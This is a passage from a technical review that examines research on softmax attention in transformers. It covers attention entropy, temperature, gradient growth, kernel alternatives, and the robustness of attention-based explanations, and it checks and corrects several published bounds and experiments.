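| 4 | 2.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 1.01 | 5.0 |

The bound in *Learning Less Is More* implies that one of 200 tokens can hold 99% of the attention weight only if the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 9.9. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 1, 200 of them typically span about 5.5, so a nearly one-hot row is very unlikely. At σ = 8, they typically span about 44.

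The value of 0.012 probably overstates the typical effect, because each entropy comes from a single query. An entropy that low requires the top score to lead the next by more than 6, but the average lead at σ = 8 is a little under 3. The derivative still guarantees the downward trend.

For small σ, Hong and Lee's theorem approximates the expected entropy as log N − (N − 1)σ²/(2N). *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, log N − v/2, where v is the variance of the scores actually in the row. For 200 tokens and σ = 1, the approximation gives 4.8, close to the measured 4.9. At σ = 4 it gives a negative entropy, so it no longer applies.

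The same theorem gives the derivative of entropy with respect to σ² as −E[Σ z_i² p_i], where the z_i are the scores. This contradicts the approximation, because the stated derivative approaches zero as σ does, while the slope of the approximation stays at −(N − 1)/(2N), or nearly −1/2. At σ = 0.1 the two differ by a factor of about 50. The paper's appendix instead gives −E[Var_p(z)]/(2σ²), which matches both the approximation and the calculation above. Both versions are negative, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion that entropy falls as variance grows.

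But variance alone does not determine entropy. If one score is 10 higher than 199 equal scores, the row's variance is only 0.5, but the top-scoring token gets 99% of the weight and the entropy is 0.1. The normally distributed scores with σ = 1 had twice the variance and an entropy of 4.9. A trained head may well have one score far above the rest, so its entropy can collapse even when the variance is low.

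Variance sensitivity also doesn't explain why the scores spread out during training. Hong and Lee tracked variance and entropy together and found similar downward trends for softmax and QK-LayerNorm, but the variance grew less with QK-LayerNorm. The growth of the scores therefore matters at least as much as softmax's response to it.

### From sharp attention to large gradients

To connect low entropy with exploding gradients, Hong and Lee use the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, ‖P‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A uniform row adds N × 1/N² = 1/N to that sum, so N uniform rows give a norm of 1. A one-hot row adds 1, so N of them give √N, or about 28 for 768 tokens. (If each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in LLaMA, uniform attention over 768 tokens already gives about 2.7.)

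The norm appears in a bound by Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*. They proved that the derivative of an attention layer's output with respect to its input has norm at most

‖P‖_F + √2 × (length of the longest input vector) × (sensitivity of the scores to the input)

The first term limits the value route and the second limits the score route. Hong and Lee argue that as attention sharpens, the first term rises towards √N and the gradients grow with it.

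But a higher upper limit doesn't mean a larger gradient. If every token attends only to itself, entropy is zero and ‖P‖_F is √N, but P is the identity matrix, so gradients pass back through it unchanged. The spectral norm of P is 1 in this case. It reaches √N only when all tokens attend to the same token, which is an extreme form of an attention sink. Even then, the gradient grows by a factor of √N only if the gradients from different tokens point in the same direction.

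The Frobenius norm is a better guide to the average case. If the gradients from different tokens are independent and random, their typical size after passing back through P is proportional to ‖P‖_F, so moving from uniform to one-hot attention makes them √N times larger. This happens because uniform attention averages the gradients, which shrinks them by a factor of √N, while one-hot attention keeps them at their original size.

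This effect seems too small to explain the explosions. With 20 tokens and five layers, the attention matrices in the small model could multiply a gradient by at most about 1,800 along the value route, but the scale of Hong and Lee's gradient plot extends to 10^10. The value matrices could add to the growth, and some of it probably comes from the loss spike, because the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error. In LLaMA, clipping scaled large gradients down to a norm of 1 before AdamW used them, so they could not have produced correspondingly large updates.

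The training runs show only that entropy, ‖P‖_F and the gradient norm are correlated. Hong and Lee also cite an appendix experiment as confirming the link between ‖P‖_F and gradient size, but that experiment does not measure gradients. They drew random rows of attention weights and plotted each row's entropy against its norm. Both measure how concentrated the row is, so their close relationship is unsurprising.

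Dasoulas and colleagues give more direct evidence that controlling the scores can prevent exploding gradients. In a 20-layer graph attention network, which applies attention to linked items such as papers that cite one another, gradients of the attention weights reached about 10^8. Dividing the scores by the sizes of the queries and inputs kept the gradients steady. But this division controls both terms of the bound, so the result does not isolate the effect of ‖P‖_F. Skip connections, which leave the scores unchanged, also helped. In a 30-layer network, they raised accuracy on one citation dataset from 29.5% to 63.5%, while the division raised it to 69.3%.

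Gradients can also explode without one-hot attention. *Mind the Gap* (2024) proves a lower bound on gradient growth in a deep network with random attention weights, where the tokens also undergo rank collapse.

Kernel attention can also have unstable gradients. Hong and Lee chose their kernels partly because ReLU, ELU+1 and the sigmoid have finite Lipschitz constants, but dividing by the row total removes the bound this puts on the gradients. If halving every query and key leaves the attention weights unchanged, a change to the halved vectors needs to be only half as large to have the same effect. Sensitivity therefore doubles with each halving, without limit. In *The Devil in Linear Transformer*, Qin, Han and colleagues (2022) proved that the derivatives of kernel attention weights are unbounded, whereas no entry of the softmax Jacobian exceeds 1/4 at τ = 1. Over 50,000 training steps, they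 measured a relative standard deviation in the gradients of 0.58 for the ELU+1 kernel and 0.25 for softmax. They did not report the ReLU kernel in that comparison, but the result is consistent with the ELU+1 kernel's weak score in Hong and Lee's table.

### Can the ReLU kernel focus?

The ReLU kernel's near-uniform weights in the 200-token test come partly from the random inputs. Each of its dot products is a sum of non-negative terms, and with many coordinates these sums are roughly equal. For a random query and keys with D coordinates, the entropy is only about 3.4/D below log N, the maximum for N tokens. With 64 coordinates, the kernel would spread its weight over the equivalent of 190 of the 200 tokens.

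This result doesn't show that the kernel is unable to focus, because with random keys there is no particular token to focus on. If a query and one key share a non-zero coordinate and every other key has a zero there, the kernel can put all its weight on that key, which softmax can only approach. The theorem therefore does not rule out entropy collapse with a ReLU kernel. It covers changes in the vectors' overall length, but training also changes their directions.

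Exact focus is limited, however, because a space with d coordinates has room for only d mutually orthogonal keys (Ghriss and Chakraborty, 2026, *Kernelized Linear Attention*). A 64-coordinate ReLU head can therefore have at most 64 keys that do not interfere with one another at all.

Similar keys are harder for the ReLU kernel to separate. Suppose two keys have length 1, no negative coordinates and a dot product of 0.9, and the query points in the direction of the first. The ReLU kernel gives them weights of 0.53 and 0.47, however long the query is. Softmax with unscaled dot products gives the first key 99% of the weight when the query has length 50. A longer key would get more weight from the ReLU kernel, but it would do so for every query that overlaps with it, not just the intended one.

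Hong and Lee value this insensitivity to query length as one source of stability, but Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Norm×Direction*, treat it as a loss of expressivity. They found that longer queries had much lower attention entropy in a vision transformer with softmax. With a plain ReLU kernel, entropy was relatively high and had no clear relationship with query length. *The Linear Attention Resurrection in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that ReLU-based attention spread its weight over all the patches of an image, whereas softmax concentrated it. In Hong and Lee's GPT-2 run, the ReLU kernel's entropy in the first layer stayed close to the maximum, so its attention there was nearly uniform.

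Hong and Lee compare training losses but not performance on other tasks, and their softmax runs had become unstable. Comparisons with softmax models that trained well are less favourable to the ReLU kernel. In *cosFormer*, Qin, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa, a text-understanding model, on WikiText-103 with softmax and with the ReLU kernel. Softmax had the lower validation loss (1.915 against 1.993). After further training on specific tasks, it was also more accurate at classifying sentiment (92.3% against 89.9%) and at judging whether one sentence follows from another (79.2% against 77.9%). The ReLU kernel was slightly better at recognising duplicate questions (88.9% against 88.4%).

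Their own method, cosFormer, adds a preference for nearby tokens to the ReLU kernel. In *Flexformer*, Zhang and Zhou (2026) compared it with several other kernels in language models trained on WikiText-103. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token; lower is better.

| Attention | 41 million parameters | 247 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 31.3 | 23.8 |
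| ELU+1 kernel | 35.6 | 29.2 |
| cosFormer | 34.2 | 26.2 |
| Hedgehog | 33.2 | 24.2 |
| Flexformer | 31.6 | 22.3 |

The fixed kernels, ELU+1 and cosFormer, did clearly worse than softmax at both sizes. In the larger model, Hedgehog, which uses learned exponential functions to restore low-entropy attention, nearly matched softmax, and Flexformer, which learns the shape of its kernel, beat it. The disadvantage of a fixed kernel depends on the task, since cosFormer averaged 56.50% accuracy on a set of long-sequence classification tasks, against 56.55% for softmax. None of these comparisons includes a sweep of learning rates, so it remains unclear whether Hedgehog and Flexformer are as stable as the ReLU kernel.

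## Lowering the softmax temperature in GPT-2

Hong and Lee compared softmax with other functions. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) kept softmax and lowered its temperature in the trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They say that a sharper softmax separates important tokens from the rest more clearly, but also makes the attention weights more sensitive to small changes in the scores, so training is harder. They advise against temperatures below 0.1.

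They measured sensitivity at many temperatures, but measured separation only at GPT-2's normal temperature, so they did not directly test their claim that sharpening improves separation.

### Which selected tokens stand apart

To measure separation for one query, the group selects the N tokens with the largest attention weights. It scales every token's embedding vector to a common length and multiplies it by the token's attention weight, then sums the results for the selected tokens to get a context vector s. A selected token is "distinguishable" if no unselected token's weighted embedding is closer to s than its own. Separability is the share of selected tokens that are distinguishable.

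Suppose three tokens have embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.6), with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If N is 2, the head selects A and B, and s is (0.6, 0.3). The weighted embeddings of A, B and C are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.57 from s. A passes, but B fails because C is slightly closer to s, even though B has three times C's weight. One of the two selected tokens passes, so separability is 1/2.

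The group ran this test on all 144 of GPT-2's heads (12 in each of 12 layers), using passages from *War and Peace*. Separability fell as N rose to about 16, then levelled off between 70% and 85%. The group concludes that a single head cannot cleanly separate more than about four-fifths of the tokens it selects, and presents this as a consequence of a theorem.

The theorem does not support such a limit. Its upper bound on separability is the average, over the selected tokens, of

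exp(−(r − ξ_i)²/(16M²))

where M is the common length of the embeddings, r is the distance from s to the nearest unselected token's weighted embedding, and ξ_i is an upper estimate of token i's own distance from s. Since r and ξ_i both lie between 0 and M, every term is at least e^(−1/16), or about 0.94. The bound therefore cannot rule out a separability of 90%.

A rate of 100% is possible if the embeddings are orthogonal and have length 1. The squared distance from s is then S − p_i² for a selected token and S + p_k² for an unselected one, where S is the sum of the squared selected weights. Every selected token therefore passes, even if attention is almost uniform. The range of 70% to 85% results from how GPT-2's embeddings are arranged and is not a general limit on softmax.

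Lowering the temperature doesn't always improve separability, since in the orthogonal case separability is already 100% at every temperature. In the example with A, B and C, halving the temperature helps, because B then passes by a narrow margin. But halving it can also reduce separability. If A and B have a dot product of −0.6, C is orthogonal to both, and the weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, both selected tokens pass before the temperature is halved, but B fails afterwards.

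The group also estimated how many tokens a head can usefully select. It added up the distances from s to the weighted embeddings of all the unselected tokens, and compared this total with the total expected if the head had selected N tokens at random. The "critical" N is the smallest at which the two totals don't differ significantly in a statistical test across the heads. The critical N was about 6% of the context, or 61 of 1,024 tokens.

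That figure is only a rough guide, because a test with more heads might have found a difference at a larger N. The paper also gives the significance level as 1% in the main text but 5% in the description of the algorithm.

Mudarisov and colleagues claim in their conference slides that the total distance falls to zero whenever the selected set is a fixed share of the context. Their proof covers only the case where the selected set grows to include the whole context, so that no unselected tokens remain to add up. With uniform weights, orthogonal embeddings of length 1 and half of the L tokens selected, the total is about 0.35√L, which grows with the context. (That attention spreads out as contexts get longer is a separate claim, with better support.)

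### Two nearly tied scores

The group's example of sensitivity is easier to check. Two tokens have scores a and a + ε, where ε is small, and all the other scores are far lower. The scores then change to a + 2ε and a, so the tokens swap places. The first score rises by 2ε and the second falls by ε, so the change has a Euclidean length of √(4ε² + ε²) = √5 ε.

The weights of the two leading tokens depend only on the gap between their scores, which has changed by 3ε. At a tie, a token's weight changes at a rate of 1/(4τ) per unit of gap, so the first token gains about 3ε/(4τ) and the second loses the same amount. The change in the weights therefore has length √2 × 3ε/(4τ), or about 1.06ε/τ. Dividing by √5 ε gives a sensitivity of about 0.47/τ.

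The paper gives the change in the weights as roughly √2 ε/τ, which would make the sensitivity 0.63/τ. That is too high, since the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian can't exceed 1/(2τ). The correct figure, 0.47/τ, is just below this maximum because part of the score change has no effect. Raising one score by 2ε and lowering the other by ε is the same as raising both by ε/2, which doesn't change the weights, and then raising the first and lowering the second by 1.5ε.

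For ε = 0.01, the exact softmax values are:

| Temperature τ | First token's weight before | First token's weight after | Change in weights ÷ change in scores | Maximum, 1/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.505 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.550 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 39 | 50 |

At τ = 0.01, a tiny change in the scores moves most of the attention from one token to the other. This change is as large as the temperature, so the weights no longer shift in proportion to it, and the ratio falls further below the maximum.

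### Correcting the bound

Mudarisov and colleagues give the limit on the norm of the softmax Jacobian as

min{1/(4τ), √2}

Both parts are wrong. The largest value of p(1 − p) is 1/4, so 1/(4τ) bounds each entry of the Jacobian, but the norm of the whole matrix can be larger. At a two-way tie the norm is 1/(2τ), twice the stated bound, because raising one score and lowering the other changes each weight through two entries.

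The paper's appendix doesn't prove the 1/(4τ) bound, and the bound doesn't follow from the paper's more general one, which covers any function that turns scores into weights. With an exponential function, the general bound contains the factor e^(R/τ), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so it grows far faster than 1/τ as the temperature falls.

Nair also rejects an earlier paper's proposed limit of 1/4 on the ratio of output change to input change at τ = 1. When he made small random changes to GPT-2's attention scores and measured the effect in several norms, the ratio reached 0.4999.

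The other part, √2, is the greatest possible distance between two rows of attention weights, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). It limits how far the weights can move in total, but not the rate at which they change with the scores. If a score change of 0.001 moves the weights by 0.05, the rate is 50 even though the movement is far below √2. The stated bound also stays at √2 for all temperatures below about 0.18, which conflicts with the group's claim that sensitivity keeps growing as 1/τ below 0.1.

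A limit of this kind does apply to what the group measured, which was the change in the weights after a perturbation of length ε, divided by ε. The weights can move by at most √2, so this ratio is at most √2/ε. The correct limit for the experiment is therefore

min{1/(2τ), √2/ε}

### The sensitivity of 144 heads

For each head and token in the text, the group drew a random direction, moved the token's row of scores a distance ε in that direction, and computed the attention weights before and after. It averaged the ratio over the tokens in each head, then reported the largest average among the 144 heads. It repeated this at a range of temperatures for three values of ε.

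According to the group, the ratio grew as 1/τ below τ = 0.1, and smaller perturbations gave larger ratios. By τ = 1 the three curves had converged and dropped by two orders of magnitude, as much as a 1/τ law would produce between τ = 0.01 and τ = 1.

The corrected limit offers a simple reason why smaller perturbations gave larger ratios:

| Size of perturbation ε | Highest possible ratio, √2/ε | Temperature below which this limit applies |
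|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,414 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3.5 |

With ε = 10, the ratio cannot exceed 0.14, so it cannot keep growing as 1/τ at low temperatures. Over most of the range, the ratio approximates a derivative only for the smallest perturbation.

The random directions also miss the worst case. At a two-way tie, only changes in the gap between the two tied scores matter. A random change to 1,024 scores spreads over all of them, so the typical response is smaller than the maximum by a factor of √1,024 = 32. At τ = 0.1, the typical response is about 0.16, while the true maximum is 5. Results from random directions could easily stay below 1/(4τ) = 2.5 even though that limit is wrong.

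Averaging over tokens makes the results even harder to interpret. At low temperatures, a row's weights barely respond unless its top tokens are nearly tied, so the average depends on how many rows are nearly tied. If the leads of the top tokens are spread smoothly down to zero, halving the temperature doubles the response of a tied row but also halves the share of rows close enough to a tie to respond. The average should then level off as τ falls. Growth as 1/τ would require many rows to stay nearly tied at every temperature tested. The paper's conclusion describes the sensitivity as "saturating at low temperature", which fits this argument better than continued growth does.

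Even a perfect measurement of the Jacobian would not show that low temperatures destabilise training. The group used an already trained GPT-2 with fixed parameters, computed no loss or parameter gradients, and trained no model at a low temperature. The experiment tests stability in the first sense, insensitivity to perturbation, but the group's warning concerns the second sense, steady training.

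### Training at lower temperatures

In *Learning to Focus*, Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025) trained 2.7-billion-parameter language models with a sharper softmax from the start, using 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 times the usual temperature. After training on 26 billion tokens, all four were more accurate on average than the standard model across a set of language benchmarks, and 0.4 was best. With 315 billion tokens of training, the model at 0.4 averaged 58.0%, against 55.8% for the standard model.

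They also cut the temperature to 0.4 in the finished standard model and trained it for another 5,000 steps. It reached 55.9%, slightly above the 55.4% of a model that had the same extra training without the cut. The Apple group's cut was much larger, from 1 to 0.1, and came in the middle of warmup rather than after training.

Khadangi (2026), in *Continuum Attention*, tested lower temperatures in models of about 5 million parameters, which he trained on short children's stories. The table gives the average validation loss over five seeds, in nats per byte; lower is better.

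| Softmax temperature | Context of 192 bytes | Context of 512 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.20 | 1.048 | 1.256 |
| Fixed at 0.30 | 1.030 | 1.175 |
| Fixed at 0.50 | 1.040 | 1.210 |
| Learned, starting at 0.30 | 1.026 | 1.200 |
| Learned, starting at 1 | 1.078 | 1.264 |

The models at τ = 0.20 did worse than those at τ = 0.30, but slightly better than those that started at τ = 1 and learned their own temperature. All the runs finished. Moderate sharpening seems to help, at least in these settings, although sensitivity at a tie is five times higher at τ = 0.2 than at τ = 1.

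Neither study tested how high the learning rate can go before training a sharper model becomes unstable, and both clipped their gradients. Ram and colleagues also used QK-Norm, which stops long queries and keys from sharpening attention further. Their results show that a model can train well with these protections at 0.3 to 0.6 of the usual softmax temperature, but they don't show that it would be as stable as a model with standard softmax if the protections were removed.

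Setting the temperature too low seems to do harm. When Ram and colleagues let each layer learn its temperature, they had to set a minimum. The best minimum was 5, or about 0.44 times the standard value of √128 ≈ 11.3. Lower minimums reduced accuracy, sometimes considerably, but did not make runs fail. The best evidence that temperatures near 0.1 are dangerous is still the Apple experiment, where early cuts to below 0.15 destabilised training.

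### Is 0.1 the right threshold?

Nothing in the mathematics singles out 0.1, since the maximum sensitivity of 1/(2τ) rises smoothly as the temperature falls.

How low a temperature of 0.1 is also depends on whether the scores were already scaled. Mudarisov and colleagues define temperature as the number that divides the raw dot products, and give √d as its usual value. GPT-2's heads have 64 coordinates, so the usual value is 8. A temperature of 0.1 is then 80 times lower than usual, and even 1 is 8 times lower. If they used scores that GPT-2 had already divided by 8, 0.1 is only 10 times lower than usual. The paper does not make clear which scores they used.

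Some models use much smaller scores. *Scalable High-Resolution Pixel-Space Image Synthesis with Hourglass Diffusion Transformers* (2024) describes image generators that scale queries and keys to length 1, so every score lies between −1 and 1 before the model multiplies it by a learned factor. After training, this factor was typically between 5 and 50, equivalent to temperatures between 0.2 and 0.02. A ban on temperatures below 0.1 would exclude much of that range. At τ = 0.1, two scaled scores could differ by at most 20, which is more than enough for sharp attention, but a head whose scores differ by only 0.2 before scaling would need a lower temperature to focus.

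In ordinary models, a minimum temperature would also need a limit on the lengths of the query and key vectors, since longer vectors sharpen attention just as well.

Mudarisov and colleagues recommend replacing softmax with other functions rather than lowering its temperature. One of these, Scalable-Softmax, is itself a temperature change. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) describes it as multiplying the scores by s log n, where n is the context length and s is a number each head learns. In that paper's version, s starts at about 1.19, which gives a temperature of about 0.12 for 1,024 tokens and below 0.1 beyond about 4,400 tokens.

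Another recommendation, Sparsemax, can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. With two tokens, it moves all the weight from one to the other as the gap between their scores changes by 2, and its Jacobian has a norm of 1 throughout that range. Softmax has the same maximum sensitivity at τ = 1/2, but the gap must change by about 4.6 to take a token from 1% of the weight to 99%. Sparsemax is therefore more selective for the same maximum sensitivity. The trade-off remains, because a head that switches between tokens over a smaller change in scores must be more sensitive somewhere in that range.

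## Attention entropy and the robustness of explanations

Mudarisov and colleagues changed GPT-2's attention scores at random. Mehrpanah and colleagues instead studied attacks that slightly alter an image to shift a vision transformer's attention without changing its answer. Such shifts matter because people often use attention weights to explain what a model did. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved a limit on how far attention can shift, and this limit depends on the lowest entropy the attention can reach.

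### Attribution and how to disturb it

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For an image classifier, the scores form a heat map over the image. Gradient-based methods score each pixel by how strongly the output changes when that pixel changes.

Attention-based methods use the attention weights from one or more layers. One such method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result equally with the identity matrix to account for the skip connection. It then multiplies the matrices from all the layers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes the final map as the row for the class token, an extra token that the model uses to classify the image.

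A tiny change to the input can overturn an attribution. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers. For the input (1.01, 1.00) the gradient is (1, 0), so all the credit goes to the first number. For (1.00, 1.01) the output is still 1.01, but all the credit goes to the second.

How fast a gradient map changes with the input depends on the output's second derivatives with respect to that input. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that stochastic gradient descent with a high learning rate keeps these derivatives small because it settles where the loss has low curvature in the parameters, which tends to mean that the output has low curvature in the input. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network without attention, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.61 to 0.10, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. The group analysed attention maps separately because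 they are not gradients.

A stable attention map may not correctly explain the model's prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that different attention weights can produce the same or nearly the same prediction.

### A limit on how far attention can move

The theorem states that a layer's sensitivity decreases as the lower bound on its attention entropy rises. The group defines sensitivity as the largest Euclidean distance between the attention map for the original input and any map that an attack could produce without taking the entropy below that bound.

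Raising the entropy floor from 0.5 to 0.6 removes maps and adds none, because every map with an entropy of at least 0.6 also has an entropy of at least 0.5. The greatest distance within the smaller set of maps therefore cannot exceed the greatest distance within the larger one. This proves only that the greatest distance never increases as the floor rises. The same argument works for any other measure of distance and any other rule that excludes more maps as it tightens.

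With two tokens, we can calculate the limit exactly. An entropy floor of 0.5 nats keeps each weight between about 0.2 and 0.8, so the two most different maps are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), which are 0.85 apart. Without a floor, they are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are 1.41 apart. The last column gives the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian that each floor allows.

| Entropy floor | Allowed weights | Greatest distance between maps | Greatest norm of J at τ = 1 |
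|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 to 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 0.69 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

The theorem doesn't give a formula for more tokens, but one follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating entropy to distance. If two maps over N tokens each have entropy of at least H, they can differ by at most 2√(log N − H). This is a strong limit only when H is close to the maximum. With 196 tokens, the maximum is 5.28. If the minimum entropy is half that, a head can still put 62% of its weight on one token for one image and 62% on a different token for another, so that the two maps differ by 0.88.

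Mehrpanah and colleagues extend the result to deep networks by claiming that the sensitivity of gradient-based maps scales with the product of the layers' attention entropies. Their theorem does not imply this, because the chain rule multiplies Jacobians and the proof does not involve any. The claim also contradicts their conclusion that sharper attention makes the maps more sensitive, since the product of entropies would shrink as attention sharpened.

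A simpler argument gives a valid bound for attention rollout. Each matrix in the product has non-negative entries and rows that sum to one, so multiplying by it cannot enlarge a change from another layer, measured as the total absolute difference in a row. The change in the rollout map is therefore at most the sum of the changes from each layer, each halved by the mixing with the identity matrix. If an attack changes every row by 0.1 in each of 12 layers, a row of the rollout map can change by at most 0.6.

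### What happened to the maps in training experiments

The group trained vision transformers from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked the maps of 500 images for each model. Each attack searched within a fixed radius for the input change that altered the map most, with a small penalty for changing the model's predictions. The group scaled the original and attacked maps to length one before measuring the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the pattern did not change, and a move from uniform attention to attention on only one of 196 patches would give a distance of about 1.36.

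| Training method | Gradient map | Final-layer attention | Attention rollout | Mean attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 5.26 |
| Smoother activation function | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 5.27 |
| Adversarial training | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.27 |
| Search for low loss curvature | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 5.27 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 5.02 |
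| High learning rate | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 5.03 |

The gradient column is not comparable with the attention columns, because the group used 10 steps of size 0.01 to attack gradient maps and 50 steps of size 0.05 to attack attention maps. (The paper also describes the softmax model behind the attention results as ViT-B/16 in one place and as the smaller ViT-Tiny in another.)

The penalty on input gradients and the high learning rate both made gradient maps more stable, but they more than doubled the sensitivity of attention rollout. A method that helps one kind of explanation can therefore harm another, though adversarial training, which trains the model on altered images, improved both.

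The two harmful methods also gave the lowest entropies, as the group's account predicts. In a wider sweep of learning rates, mean first-layer entropy fell from 5.3 at a rate of 0.001 to 4.0 at 0.45, and maps further from uniform were more sensitive. An entropy of 4.0 still corresponds to about 55 patches with substantial weight, so none of this was entropy collapse.

The theorem probably does not explain these results. It depends on the lowest entropy a layer could reach, while the table gives the average entropy the layers had. Mehrpanah and colleagues take the minimum from the Apple group's bound, which can already be below a millionth for a head in an untrained ViT-B/16. With a minimum that low, the theorem would allow two maps to differ by almost 1.41 in every row of the table, so it could not explain a rise from 0.12 to 0.35. A high learning rate also enlarges the query and key matrices,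 which makes attention change more for a given change in the input. This could raise sensitivity regardless of entropy.

The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, fit the entropy account poorly. There, the high learning rate reduced the sensitivity of the final layer's attention from 0.91 to 0.00, even though it lowered entropy very slightly. The rollout score rose from 0.70 to 0.77.

The CIFAR-10 entropies are suspicious. Both models averaged 4.1588, against a maximum of 4.1589, and two maps that close to uniform could differ by only about 0.02 on the group's scale. To reach 0.91, an attack would have to make the attention far sharper than it was on the original images. Alternatively, the entropies may be wrong. For models whose weights did not sum to one, the group applied a softmax before calculating entropy. If they did the same to weights that already came from a softmax, even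 a one-hot row over 64 patches would appear to have entropy 4.14.

Nishankar and colleagues provide better evidence that flat maps are stable. They compared 13 attribution methods and found that, on ViT-B/16, attention rollout changed least under small random perturbations, scoring 0.09 against 0.19 for the next most stable method. But its maps were nearly flat, and their highest-scoring pixel fell within the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random pixel. Robustness alone therefore doesn't show that a map is informative, since a uniform map would be perfectly robust without explaining anything.

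### Attention without normalisation

Mehrpanah and colleagues blame the normalisation in softmax, which forces each row of weights to sum to one. To test this, they replaced softmax with a kernel that applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, to the queries and keys and then takes their dot products. Unlike Hong and Lee's kernels, this one does not divide each dot product by the row's total.

The high learning rate now made most of the attention maps more robust. Sensitivity fell from 0.47 to 0.33 for the final layer and from 0.29 to 0.17 for rollout, while mean entropy fell from 4.66 to 4.22. Attention maps can therefore be robust when entropy is low. However, the sensitivity of a method that combines attention with gradients rose from 0.73 to 1.01.

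These gains started from a worse baseline. With standard training, the softmax model scored 0.14 for the final layer and 0.12 for rollout, so it was more robust than the improved kernel model on both measures. The kernel model is more robust on rollout only when both models use the high learning rate.

The benefit also depended on GELU. When ReLU, ELU+1, Softplus or cosine similarity replaced it, maps further from uniform were again more sensitive, although none of these versions normalised the weights. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, the high learning rate raised the GELU model's rollout sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.61.

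The group acknowledges that removing normalisation is not sufficient, but calls it necessary. Their own results count against that, because adversarial training made attention maps more robust in the softmax model on Imagenette. The theorem also gives no reason to expect removing normalisation to help. Weights that must sum to one can move only a limited distance, and removing that constraint removes the limit.

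### How far and how fast

An entropy floor limits how far attention weights can move in total, but robustness to a small attack depends mainly on how far they move for a given change in the input.

A short proof in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) shows why, with two tokens, an entropy floor does not lower the largest possible spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian. At τ = 1, this norm is the largest variance, under the attention weights, that a list of numbers with Euclidean length 1 can have. For two equal weights, the list (0.71, −0.71) gives the largest variance, 1/2, which is also the highest the norm can be for any weights. Equal weights also have the highest possible entropy for two tokens, so no floor can exclude them, and the last column of the two-token table is the same in every row.

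With many tokens, an entropy floor near the maximum limits the rate because it rules out rows in which two tokens hold nearly all the weight. A moderate floor limits it much less. With 196 tokens and a floor at half the maximum, two tokens can still hold 35% of the weight each, which gives a norm of 0.35/τ, or 70% of the overall limit. Nair found that real heads can come close to the overall limit in both GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, where the measured sensitivity reached 0.4995 in at least one norm.

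The rate also depends on how quickly the scores change with the input, which entropy does not measure. For example, two heads might each divide attention between two tokens depending on an input x, with a gap between the scores of 1.39 tanh(x) in the first head and 1.39 tanh(100x) in the second. Both heads have an entropy floor of 0.5 and a range of 0.85. But at x = 0 the second head's weights change 100 times faster, and moving x from −0.03 to 0.03 takes them across almost their whole range.

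Which of two rows looks more robust can depend on the size of the attack. Suppose one row has weights (0.5, 0.5) and another has (0.99, 0.01), both at τ = 1. An attacker who can change the gap between the two scores by 0.2 can move the first row by a Euclidean distance of 0.07 and the second by only 0.003. With a change of 10, the distances are 0.71 for the first row and 1.39 for the second.

The theorem therefore supports a trade-off between expressivity and the total distance attention can move. A head that can put nearly all its weight on any token must be able to reach low entropy, and an attacker with enough freedom could move nearly all of that weight elsewhere. This nearly restates what it means for a head to be expressive. It does not follow that sharper attention reacts more strongly to small changes or makes training less stable.

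Separating range from rate would require attacks of several sizes on models with similar query and key norms but different entropies. Raising the temperature, which the group mentions as another way to make maps more robust, would not separate them, because it lowers the maximum rate and, when the scores are bounded, also the range.

A guarantee against small attacks has to specify how large a change it covers. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds random noise to the input many times and certifies which pixels of the resulting map stay the same for every input change within a stated radius.

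## Measured sensitivity in a vision transformer

Yudin and colleagues measured how strongly attention weights respond to their scores in a trained ViT-L, a large vision transformer. To do this, they found a way to estimate the norm of the softmax Jacobian from just two attention weights. They then trained other vision transformers to keep this norm small and measured the effect on accuracy.

### An estimate from two weights

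Let p₁ and p₂ be the largest and second-largest weights in a row. At τ = 1, the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian is at least p₂ and at most

p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂)

For the row (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) from the worked example, the upper bound is 0.386 and the true norm is 0.371.

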